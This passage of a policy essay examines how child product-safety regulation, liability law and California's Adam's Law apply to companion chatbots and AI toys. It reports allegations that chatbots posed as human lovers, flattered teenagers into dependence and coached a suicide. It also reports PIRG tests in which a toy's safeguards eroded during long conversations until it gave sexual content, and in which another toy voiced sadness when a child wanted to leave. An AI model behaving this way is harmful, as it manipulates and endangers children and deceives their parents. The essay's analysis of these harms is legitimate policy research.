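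That is a fall of 89 percent, but packaging does not account for all of it. Emergency care improved over those decades, and some of the products became less common or less toxic. In 1996, Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, tried to isolate the effect of packaging on deaths from medicines by estimating how many children would have died without it. Packaging World's *CR packaging matters* gives the result as 460 lives saved between 1974 and 1992, or 45 percent fewer deaths than projected. Rodgers was assessing his own agency's policy, and the estimate depends on the accuracy of the projection, which has to allow for the general decline in child deaths and for changes in how many drugs families kept at home.

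The economist W. Kip Viscusi reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Lulling Effect* (1984). He found that the 1972 cap requirement had no significant effect on aspirin poisoning rates, while poisonings from painkillers as a group rose. He argued that some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open, that others kept bottles within reach because they thought the caps were childproof, and that this carelessness spread to medicines without safety caps. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), he extended the criticism to the CPSC's work in general and concluded that any benefit was too small to estimate reliably.

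The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Rodgers counted deaths and Viscusi looked at poisonings. A child slowed down by a cap may swallow two tablets instead of twenty, which would still count as a poisoning but would be much less likely to kill her. Painkiller poisonings may also have risen because families kept more of these medicines at home, where children could find them, rather than because of carelessness. Viscusi's interpretation therefore depends on how well the analysis accounts for sales.

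Cigarette lighters allow a cleaner test of whether parents relax enough to cancel out the benefit of a safer product. Before the CPSC required child-resistant lighters in 1994, researchers working for a manufacturer gave them to 200 households with young children. Parents' concern about lighter safety fell by 37 percent, but only 5 percent of the children could work the new lighter, compared with 38 percent for an ordinary one. Children would have had to get hold of lighters more than seven times as often to cancel out the benefit.

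After the rule, the rate of injuries from cigarette lighters also fell, by 78 percent among children under five and by 37 percent among adults. The decline in smoking should have affected both groups, so much of the difference is probably due to the rule.

Viscusi was therefore probably right that safety devices make parents less careful, but the evidence on lighters suggests that a good device still does more good than harm, though a weak one might not. Rodgers also warned that child-resistant does not mean childproof and that safe storage matters most. The lulling effect could be a greater problem for an AI toy with a safety label, because parents might stop listening to its conversations. The label would have to rest on tests that reliably predict what the toy will tell a child.

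### When a voluntary standard is enough

Voluntary standards seem to work best when the fix leaves the product's appeal intact. A baby walker that stops at the top of the stairs still works as intended, so a manufacturer loses little by selling it, but weakening the magnets in a magnet set removes the fun. Cordless blinds were in between because they worked well but cost more, and the industry accepted them first for ready-made products. A voluntary standard for companion chatbots would therefore probably deal better with explicit answers than with emotional dependence. A developer can block explicit answers without making the chatbot much less appealing, but many users come for the warmth and constant availability that may foster dependence.

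The threat of regulation also contributed to the walker standard. ASTM added the stair-fall test after the CPSC had begun to write its own rule, and everyone involved knew that an adequate voluntary standard would end that effort. We cannot tell what the industry would have done without this pressure. Such pressure does not always work, as the CPSC's decades of pressing window-blind makers show. The threat is also weaker when an industry expects to win in court, and the blind makers did win in 2023.

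Even a good voluntary standard does not cover companies that choose not to follow it. This mattered only moderately for baby walkers, which had few suppliers. It could matter much more for AI toys and chatbots if many small companies build products on models that anyone can download.

Child-resistant packaging provides little evidence about the choice between voluntary and mandatory standards, because a federal law required it. The other three cases are too few to prove a general rule, but they show a gap in the 2008 reform. Section 104 made walkers easy to regulate because they are made for infants. Magnet sets and window blinds also injured children, but they were sold to adults, so the CPSC had to make the full set of findings, and it lost in court both times. A general chatbot is not a children's product either, however many children use it. If the CPSC has authority over chatbots at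 all, a safety rule for them would have to meet the same tests that the magnet and window-cord rules failed, unless Congress again eased the requirements.

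## When it pays to act before harm is proven

The CPSC lost in court over magnets and window cords even though both hazards had been injuring children for years. Regulators have even less evidence about a new product. If they act early, they will sometimes restrict a safe product, and if they wait, people will sometimes get hurt. Which mistake is worse depends partly on what else restrains the company in the meantime, especially the threat of lawsuits.

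### Lawsuits or rules

Safety rules and liability (the threat of having to pay damages) can both make companies more careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that help decide between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

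Liability works well when a company understands its product's risks better than a regulator does, because the company can then choose the cheapest precaution that works. A chatbot company has this advantage because it holds the conversations, the complaints and the results of its own tests. But the advantage is smaller than it looks, because researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work, as Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A company may also prefer not to learn about a risk. Fisher-Price, for example, never completed research on the slope of its sleeper.

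A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it, a problem Shavell (1986) analyzed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company with $1 million in assets that causes $100 million of harm can lose only $1 million. A large chatbot developer can pay damages for individual deaths, though perhaps not for a harm that affects millions of people. A start-up that builds a companion chatbot on a free model may have almost nothing to lose. Insurance could cover the damages a company cannot pay, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes it as the way the liability system works in practice. But insurance makes companies safer only if insurers check how careful their customers are.

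Some companies are never sued for the harm they cause. Victims may not know what harmed them, or may be unable to prove it because the harm has many possible causes. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) compares AI harms with privacy and public health harms, which can stay hidden. Parents who never see their daughter's conversations with a chatbot may not connect it with her depression. But if they obtain the conversations, they have a fuller record than most people who sue over a psychological injury.

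Lawsuits also face legal obstacles. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over content that other people post, and courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, not services. These obstacles may be weakening. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, reports that a federal court in California allowed claims that social media platforms were defective because they lacked parental and screen-time controls. When Google defended its Section 230 protection before the Supreme Court, its lawyer said she was worried about product liability claims, not defamation claims.

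Liability costs little until somebody is hurt, while regulators have to check safe products as well as dangerous ones, so lawsuits are cheaper when harm is rare. But proving harm one victim at a time is expensive when there are many victims, and one test of a chatbot with 50 million users would cost very little per user. The total cost of testing would depend on how often the developer had to repeat it, and Ball says that models change almost weekly.

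For chatbots, some of Shavell's conditions therefore favor regulation and others favor liability. The best reason to regulate is probably that developers may escape suit, especially when psychological harm builds up slowly. Liability may provide much of the needed deterrence when a large developer causes a clear physical injury. Shavell also argued more generally, in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), that society usually does better with both, because regulators lack perfect information and companies may escape suit or be unable to pay.

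### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting early

A simple model compares two expected costs, each of which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability:

expected cost of waiting = p × h × N

expected cost of acting early = (1 − p) × B

Here p is the probability that the product is harmful, given what people know at launch. If the product is harmful, h is the average harm per user per year, in money. N is the exposure during the delay, which is the number of users multiplied by the years until the government acts. B is the benefit users lose if the government holds back a safe product.

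Suppose a toy and a chatbot each have a one in ten chance of being harmful. A harmful one would seriously injure one user in 100,000 each year. If each injury counts as a loss of $5 million, h is $50. A government that waits takes five years to act, about as long as in the magnet case. A government that acts early holds the product back for six months while a laboratory tests it. The test costs $5 million whether or not the product is safe, so the table adds it separately. A safe product is worth $40 a year to each user.

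The toy gains 10,000 users a year, while the chatbot gains 50 million almost at once. The chatbot's growth is realistic, since ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025).

| | Slowly adopted toy | Quickly adopted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Years of use during a five-year delay, all users together | 125,000 | 250 million |
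| **Expected cost of waiting** | **$625,000** | **$1.25 billion** |
| Years of use lost in a six-month hold | 1,250 | 25 million |
| Expected benefit lost | $45,000 | $900 million |
| Cost of the test | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Expected cost of acting early** | **About $5 million** | **About $905 million** |

For the chatbot, acting early costs less than waiting. The opposite is true for the toy, because testing it costs eight times its expected harm, whereas testing the chatbot costs only ten cents per user. Fast adoption alone doesn't explain the difference, because it increases both the harm from waiting and the benefit lost while a product is on hold.

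The result for the chatbot is quite sensitive to the assumptions. Waiting would be cheaper if the average user valued the chatbot at more than about $55 a year. It would also be cheaper if the government could act after one year, because the expected harm would fall to $250 million. Good injury surveillance is therefore a partial substitute for acting early.

The model also assumes that the test would catch the hazard and that the only way to act early is to hold back the whole product. Milder measures would preserve more of the product's benefit. A developer could release a chatbot to one million people for a year before offering it to the other 49 million. If it were as harmful as in the example, about ten of the first million users would be seriously injured, which might be enough to notice if somebody recorded the cases and compared them with the base rate.

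### Collingridge's dilemma

The probability of harm is hardest to estimate when a product is new, which is also when the product is easiest to change. By the time its effects are clear, companies and users depend on it and resist changes. This problem is called Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980).

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the dilemma is real but that regulators have often coped with it. Many new technologies create familiar kinds of risk. A new engine, for example, emits exhaust gases that chemists already understand. The risks of civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to calculate, but relatively few trained operators run the systems, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Regulators have had more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm, risks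 that depend heavily on how people respond, and technologies with broad, poorly defined capabilities.

The battery in an AI toy poses a familiar risk that existing tests can deal with. The emotional effects of a companion chatbot arguably fall into all three difficult groups. Updates make chatbots easier to control than cribs were, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. A company that profits from long conversations will not want to shorten them, and users who have grown attached to a companion may also object.

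Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can reverse or correct later, rather than relying on better prediction. A staged release or a pause with a fixed end date fits this advice. A permanent ban fits it less well, because it also stops people from learning how the product would have affected its users.

### What drug approval can and cannot establish

Drug approval is the main example of regulating before harm occurs, but it also grew out of disasters. After the sulfanilamide poisonings, the 1938 Act made companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The sedative thalidomide later caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, and in 1962 Congress responded by also requiring evidence that a drug works.

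Companies now test most drugs on people in three phases. In the largest trials, researchers usually assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a clear difference in outcomes is good evidence that the drug caused it. Randomization deals with the base-rate problem that makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a user's depression.

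Trials are much worse at ruling out rare harms. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that its rate is below about 3/n, or one in 1,000 for a trial of 3,000 patients. Researchers would need about 300,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one person in 100,000. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, considers it almost certain that new risks will appear once a larger and more varied population takes a drug.

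The process is also slow, taking about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device, according to Brookings. At one update a week, a chatbot would go through more than 400 versions in nine years. *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, a Regulatory Review summary of Sharkey's work, explains that the traditional system would require a separate submission for each modification. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is therefore moving toward monitoring AI medical devices after they go on sale. Ball would have regulators oversee the company and its safety practices, because a particular model soon goes out of date.

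Some people still want approval or something close to it. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to consider it seriously for the most capable AI systems. Danny Weiss of the advocacy group Common Sense Media compares AI products for children to car seats, which have to pass tests before parents can buy them, according to Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*. The comparison is a fair argument for some testing, but it is much easier to define failure in a crash test than in a test of an AI product.

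Trials might work better for features that outlast a single model, because the results would stay useful after the next update. For example, researchers could give volunteers a companion chatbot with or without heavy flattery and measure their loneliness and dependence over several months. They could detect common effects this way, but would learn almost nothing about suicide because it is too rare.

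### Objections to acting early

When a regulator holds back a product that turns out to be safe, the loss is easy to overlook because nobody can name the people it would have helped. Governor Newsom raised this concern about AB 1064, a California bill on children's use of chatbots, which he vetoed before the 2026 measures. Transformer reported that he said the bill was so broad that it could lead to a "total ban" on minors using chatbots.

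Sharkey cites the law professor Thomas Merrill, who makes the same point about fracking, a way of releasing oil and gas by cracking rock with high-pressure fluid. Europe held back because of the risks, while the United States went ahead, and many of the feared harms never appeared. But one success is weak evidence for the policy, and the United States took the same approach to the Rock 'n Play with much worse results.

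Early rules can also target the wrong hazard. The first federal rule on baby walkers dealt with crushed fingers and did not mention stairs. For AI, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated risk assessments cannot reliably predict harms that emerge only when people use a system. Regulators could require precautions that do not depend on predicting the hazard, such as monitoring after release and the ability to withdraw an update quickly. These rules are harder to enforce than a limit on lead in paint, because an inspector has to judge whether a company's monitoring is good enough.

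Strict rules may benefit established companies, because a $5 million test is a minor expense for a large developer but could keep a start-up out of the market. Ball warns that rules for the most advanced models will come to cover smaller firms as technology advances. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring expensive tests only once a product has many users, which also fits the model above. But small companies are the most likely to be unable to pay damages, so their users would have less protection from both rules and lawsuits.

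Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should prevent possible harm even without proof. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this gives no guidance, because every choice carries some risk, including the choice to regulate. A ban on companion chatbots, for example, might protect some teenagers from dependence but leave others with nobody to talk to at night. The principle seems to give a clear answer only because people focus on some risks and ignore the rest.

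Sunstein's objection works well against the strong form of the precautionary principle, but not against acting early in general. Under the model above, a hold can still be the better choice after losses on both sides are counted. Sunstein also supported some precautions against catastrophic risks. The losses often differ in kind, since a death is permanent, while most people who wait six months for a chatbot can still enjoy it afterward. But a delay could also lead to a death if the chatbot would have prevented a suicide.

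### What lawsuits can reveal

Sharkey argues that lawsuits can produce the information that regulators lack. When fracking began, for example, nobody knew enough about it to design good rules. In such a "transitional" period, injured people sue, companies have a reason to study their products, and courts and firms try different remedies. Regulators can later turn what works into general rules. This process can continue after regulators approve a product. In a passage Sharkey quotes, the Supreme Court has observed that lawsuits uncover unknown drug hazards and encourage companies to disclose risks promptly. Insurers can add to the information by comparing risks across the companies they cover.

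The crib cases support part of this argument. Much of what is public about the failed Travel-Lite recall comes from court records. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which neither an emergency department nor a complaint website can do. For chatbots, these documents could include test results and staff messages about known problems.

Lawsuits are a poor way to detect harm early. Someone has to be hurt, suspect the product and find a lawyer before a court can order a company to disclose anything. Many cases end in confidential settlements, so the company's documents may never reach the public or a regulator. The people who sue are not representative of all users, so lawsuits can reveal how a harm happened but not how common it is.

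Ifeoma Ajunwa, reviewing Sharkey's article for Jotwell in 2025, raised further doubts. Courts award damages for harm that a victim can quantify, but harm to privacy or reputation is difficult to quantify. AI companies also have far more money and lawyers than most people who might sue them. Ajunwa worried that developers would "break things and pay damages later", but still considered Sharkey's proposal a useful stopgap.

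Approval can also cut off this source of information. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most product liability claims under state law. Sharkey's solution, as described in The Regulatory Review, is to let a claim proceed if it presents evidence of a risk that the agency did not consider. Ball's plan for AI would similarly protect developers from suits over customers' misuse of their models if they obtained voluntary certification from private bodies under government oversight. That protection might persuade more companies to accept outside checks, but the public would lose whatever those lawsuits might have revealed.

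## Laws on companion chatbots passed after deaths

California passed both of its laws on companion chatbots after teenagers had died and their parents had sued. The first, SB 243, mainly requires disclosures and suicide-prevention measures. The second, Adam's Law, also requires companies to assess a chatbot's risks to children before releasing it, so a law passed after a death can still largely regulate products before they cause harm.

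### Two deaths and two laws

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. The year before, he had begun using Character.AI, an app in which people talk with fictional characters generated by a language model. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, later in 2024. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that the company designed the app to manipulate users like her son, that the program presented itself as a real person and a lover, and that his mental health declined severely soon after he started using it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

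Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with his studies, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, a law firm's summary of the complaint. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also alleged that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations with the technology it used to block requests for copyrighted material, but never did.

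OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) covers the company's answer to the court, which said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. Even if true, these claims do not settle the case. A chatbot can recommend help many times and still do harm in its other replies, though a boy with long-standing suicidal thoughts might also have died without ever using one.

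California's SB 243 became law on October 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), and took effect the following January. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the law's main requirements. A company must tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it is a person. It must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to a crisis line. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexual content. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

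More lawsuits followed within weeks. Fortune (2025) reported that lawyers had filed seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

The legislature passed Adam's Law (SB 1119) on August 31, 2026, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Governor Newsom signed it on September 10. It was one of 13 bills on children and technology that he signed that day, according to LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, stated as fact that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT". His parents allege this,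 and the near-unanimous vote does not establish that it is true.

Adam's Law came 17 months after the death it commemorates, and its main duties begin about 27 months after that death. The button-battery rule took almost three years from Reese Hamsmith's death, and the rule on folding cribs took 14 years from Danny Keysar's. This may be partly because the parents in the chatbot cases had their children's conversations and could connect the deaths with a product almost at once. California also had earlier bills to build on. When Newsom vetoed the stricter AB 1064 in 2025, he promised to work on a new bill the next year (veto message, California Legislature, *AB 1064*). Padilla's office says that Adam's Law builds on parts of the vetoed bill. The legislature also did not have to settle technical details such as how hard a toddler can push, and it left much of the technical work to the companies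 and their auditors.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict product liability, an injured person can win by showing that a product defect caused the injury, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The rule applies only to products, so chatbot companies have a strong reason to argue that they provide a service or publish speech. The Raines also sued for negligence, which requires proof of carelessness but does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

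The best-known ruling came on May 21, 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies. The company had asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would support a valid legal claim. Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

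This distinction is much harder to apply to flattery than to a missing age check, which is clearly a matter of design. Each flattering reply is text, which looks like expression, but nobody at the company wrote it, and a tendency to flatter across millions of conversations comes from how the developer trained and adjusted the model. Under Conway's approach, plaintiffs probably do better challenging that tendency than a particular message.

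The company also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Conway replied that she was "not prepared to hold" at that point that a language model's output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. In July 2025 Conway denied a request to certify an early appeal (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*), and the settlement ended the case before a higher court could review the question.

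Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes it as rejecting the blanket argument that software cannot be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it left open whether the chatbot was a product. The two readings are fairly close in practice, because Conway accepted that the chatbot could be a product for some claims before hearing evidence at trial, and her decision does not bind other courts. Law professor Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

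The suits against OpenAI have not gone far enough to settle the matter. On February 3, 2026, a California judge grouped twelve of them, including the Raines', under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). The title does not mean that the court considers ChatGPT a product. According to Mondaq's article, the court in the Raine case had not resolved whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death. The families were still fighting their cases on December 1, 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared. One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

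A separate suit over two deaths is in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims. He did not address who was responsible for the deaths.

State governments have mostly turned to lawsuits instead. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT aggressively while hiding serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also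 allege that it used flattery and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent.

A claim that a company misled its customers can probably succeed whether the chatbot is a product or a service, so the states may avoid the problem the families face. But the states coordinated their eight suits and use the same lawyers, and large parts of the complaints are identical, so the suits are not independent judgments about ChatGPT. OpenAI had already been answering questions from a wider group of attorneys general. It said in June that it took their concerns seriously and was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

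A chatbot could be a product in these lawsuits and still fall outside the CPSC's authority, which depends on the 1972 Act.

### What Adam's Law requires

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text of Adam's Law. The law defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, not how the company advertises it. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect it to cover some general chatbots as well as companion apps. The law exempts customer service bots and some video game characters.

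A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that excludes children only has to follow the law's rules on age and describe publicly how it does so. Most of the law's other duties apply to companies that admit children.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the company must assess and document the risks to children. It must also take reasonable measures against any risk it finds. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, serious invasions of privacy, unlawful discrimination and severe psychological harm. The company must describe its tests and, if it used only publicly available ones, explain why it did not run others.

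Including psychological harm fills a gap in the 1972 Act, but the harm must be severe and one that a "reasonable child" would suffer. A company might argue that this excludes distress that only an unusually vulnerable child would feel. Suicide and self-harm should still count because they are physical harms, to which the law does not apply the "reasonable child" test.

By default, a child can use a chatbot for one hour at a time and for two hours a day across all of the company's chatbots, and push notifications are off. The chatbot may not carry information from earlier conversations into new ones, although companies can relax this for users aged 16 and 17 if they add certain safeguards. Garcia (2025) had criticized this kind of memory in Senate testimony, saying it captures a psychiatric profile of children. Only a parent with a linked account can change the limits. A teenager could presumably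 get around the daily limit by switching to another company's chatbot.

The crisis protocol requires the chatbot to refer a child to a crisis service when needed. If the company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to contact a crisis line, or do both. The company can therefore comply without alerting a parent at that stage.

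Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, claiming to be human or conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering a child excessively, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot also may not discourage a child from taking a safety concern to a suitable adult. This list closely follows what parents have alleged in court, so incidents shaped the content of this part of the law.

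Every two years, an independent auditor must check whether the company complies with the law. The company must send a summary to the state attorney general and publish a shorter one. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. The law contains two versions of the audit section, both of which include these duties, and another bill, AB 1405, determines which one applies.

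The duties start at different times:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The law takes effect, including the duty to determine users' ages or protect everyone |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, default limits, crisis protocols, limits on advertising, and record-keeping after serious self-harm or a death |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general to open a complaint system |
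| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of chatbots already on the market |
| January 1, 2032 | End of the audit exemption for companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue |

The schedule seems to leave minors without some protections for six months. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors without delaying the deletion until the replacements begin, so the three-hour reminders and the measures against sexual content would end on January 1, 2027. SB 243's suicide protocol stays in force for users of all ages.

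Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. One negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost a company up to $500 million, while the CPSC's maximum for a related series of violations is $17.15 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but only over violations of the rules on the crisis protocol, the safeguards and default limits, the AI notices and the banned behavior. Only a prosecutor can sue a company for skipping the risk assessment.

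The risk assessment is the law's most anticipatory part, because it applies before release and covers harms unrelated to Adam's case. But it is much weaker than approval, because the company assesses its own chatbot, no regulator has to agree with the result, and the law sets no level of risk at which the company must cancel the release. The company is also the first to judge whether an update changes the chatbot "materially" and so needs a new assessment.

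### No duty to report a death to a regulator

Adam's Law requires a company that knows a child has died or seriously harmed himself to notify a parent, if practicable and not already done. The company must also preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. It does not have to tell the attorney general or any other agency, but a crib manufacturer that learns of a death may have to report it to the CPSC within 24 hours.

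The wording could narrow even this duty. It applies when the company knows of a death or serious self-harm "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot. This could mean that the company learned of the event from the conversations, or that the conversations led to it. On the second reading, a company that denies causation, as OpenAI does in Adam's case, could say the duty never arose. Often a company will not know at all, because an inactive account looks the same whether the child has died or lost interest.

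The state will also get some information in other ways. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. This figure will be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean more distress, better detection or more users. The public will be able to report incidents through the attorney general's complaint system, and companies must let third parties report incidents to them. But parents will file a complaint only if they suspect the chatbot, and companies don't have to share the reports they receive.

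An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in April 2026, would have made more of this information available. It required annual audits, with the full reports going to the attorney general. The attorney general would have published a yearly report on trends and let qualified researchers study anonymized audit data. The public could have read summaries of reported incidents. The final law keeps safety duties for individual companies but contains none of these provisions, which leaves the state without its best means of noticing patterns across companies.

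### Objections to the law

Age checks affect adults too, because a company has to check everyone to identify the children. For apps, the check may reveal very little. Eichen and Leong explain that a phone's operating system will collect the user's age at setup and share only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. Checking age in a browser is harder because the state's proposed rules do not accept a user's own statement of age. They would allow facial analysis, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. The cryptographic methods would resolve most of the privacy objection, but companies would not have to use them.

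A company can avoid age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children. Adults would then face the two-hour daily limit until the company knew they were adults. Few companies are likely to accept this for a general chatbot, so most will probably check ages.

The law also creates privacy risks for children. For three years, a company must preserve some of a child's most intimate conversations and may not delete the account. There is good reason to keep these records, which could show what happened and which families may need in court. Alerting a parent can be dangerous if the parent is contributing to the problem, and a child who expects an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot. As a partial safeguard, the company must tell the child about the alert, and during a crisis it should not send one that would put the child at risk of serious harm.

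Some children may lose access to help under Adam's Law. Newsom had earlier vetoed AB 1064 partly because of concern about lost access, and Adam's Law keeps chatbots available to children and explicitly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But companies can avoid most of their duties under the law by excluding minors, and some probably will. The time limits also have no explicit exception for a child in distress, although the crisis protocol should at least provide a referral. How much this matters depends on whether chatbots help such children more than they harm them. The lawsuits cannot show whether they do, because children who benefited have no reason to sue.

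Industry groups objected mainly to the cost. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119*, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version overly prescriptive, and American Innovators Network said it would be disproportionately expensive for start-ups. The audit exemption until 2032 largely addresses the second complaint, but it also leaves the companies least able to pay damages without an outside check for several years.

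The list of banned behavior may also face a First Amendment challenge, since it restricts what a chatbot may say to a child. If courts treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, the duties to assess risks and limit session times may be easier to defend than the ban on flattery.

### Other governments

Other states and Congress have taken up the same problem. Colorado's 2026 law requires companies to estimate users' ages for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong. In October 2025, after parents testified to Congress about their children's use of chatbots, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of October 26, 2025* (2025). As introduced, the bill would ban AI companions for minors, a much stricter rule than California's limits. Any bill not enacted before the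 new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. They would require a pop-up reminding users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and would require a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly states an intention to commit suicide. A provider would have to assess the safety of its service at launch and again when it reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The provider would send its assessment to the government, while a company in California can keep its full assessment in its own files.

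## Restrictions on AI toys before recorded injuries

Adam's Law lets companies keep offering chatbots to children under certain conditions. California and New York have gone further with AI toys, banning their sale for several years, although the CPSC has reported no injuries from them. Much of the evidence for the bans came from an advocacy group that bought a few toys and talked to them.

### What the toy tests found

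The U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG) first tested toys that use language models in 2025. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group bought four toys for about $100 to $200 each but could fully test only three, because the fourth could not hold an internet connection. The three were Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to the AI model of that name; Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy; and Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on a screen.

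The researchers set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, while Kumma had no age setting. They asked about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also brought up sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In the short exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge these subjects or refer the user to an adult.

In the longer conversations, Kumma's safeguards failed. When a researcher mentioned a sexual topic, the bear described it in increasing detail and added new ideas, including role play between teachers and students. Kumma ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a user who approaches a forbidden topic gradually may get answers that the model would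 have refused at the start. Miko 3 largely avoided this problem because it retained almost nothing between prompts, though that probably also made it less engaging. Kumma failed within an hour, so the one-hour session limit in Adam's Law might not prevent similar failures in chatbot apps.

Miko 3 had a different weakness in how it responded when researchers talked about leaving. When a researcher asked how it would feel if the researcher left, it said it would be "very sad". When a researcher said "I want to play with my friends", it started playing a nursery rhyme video. PIRG could not tell whether the company had designed these responses to keep children playing.

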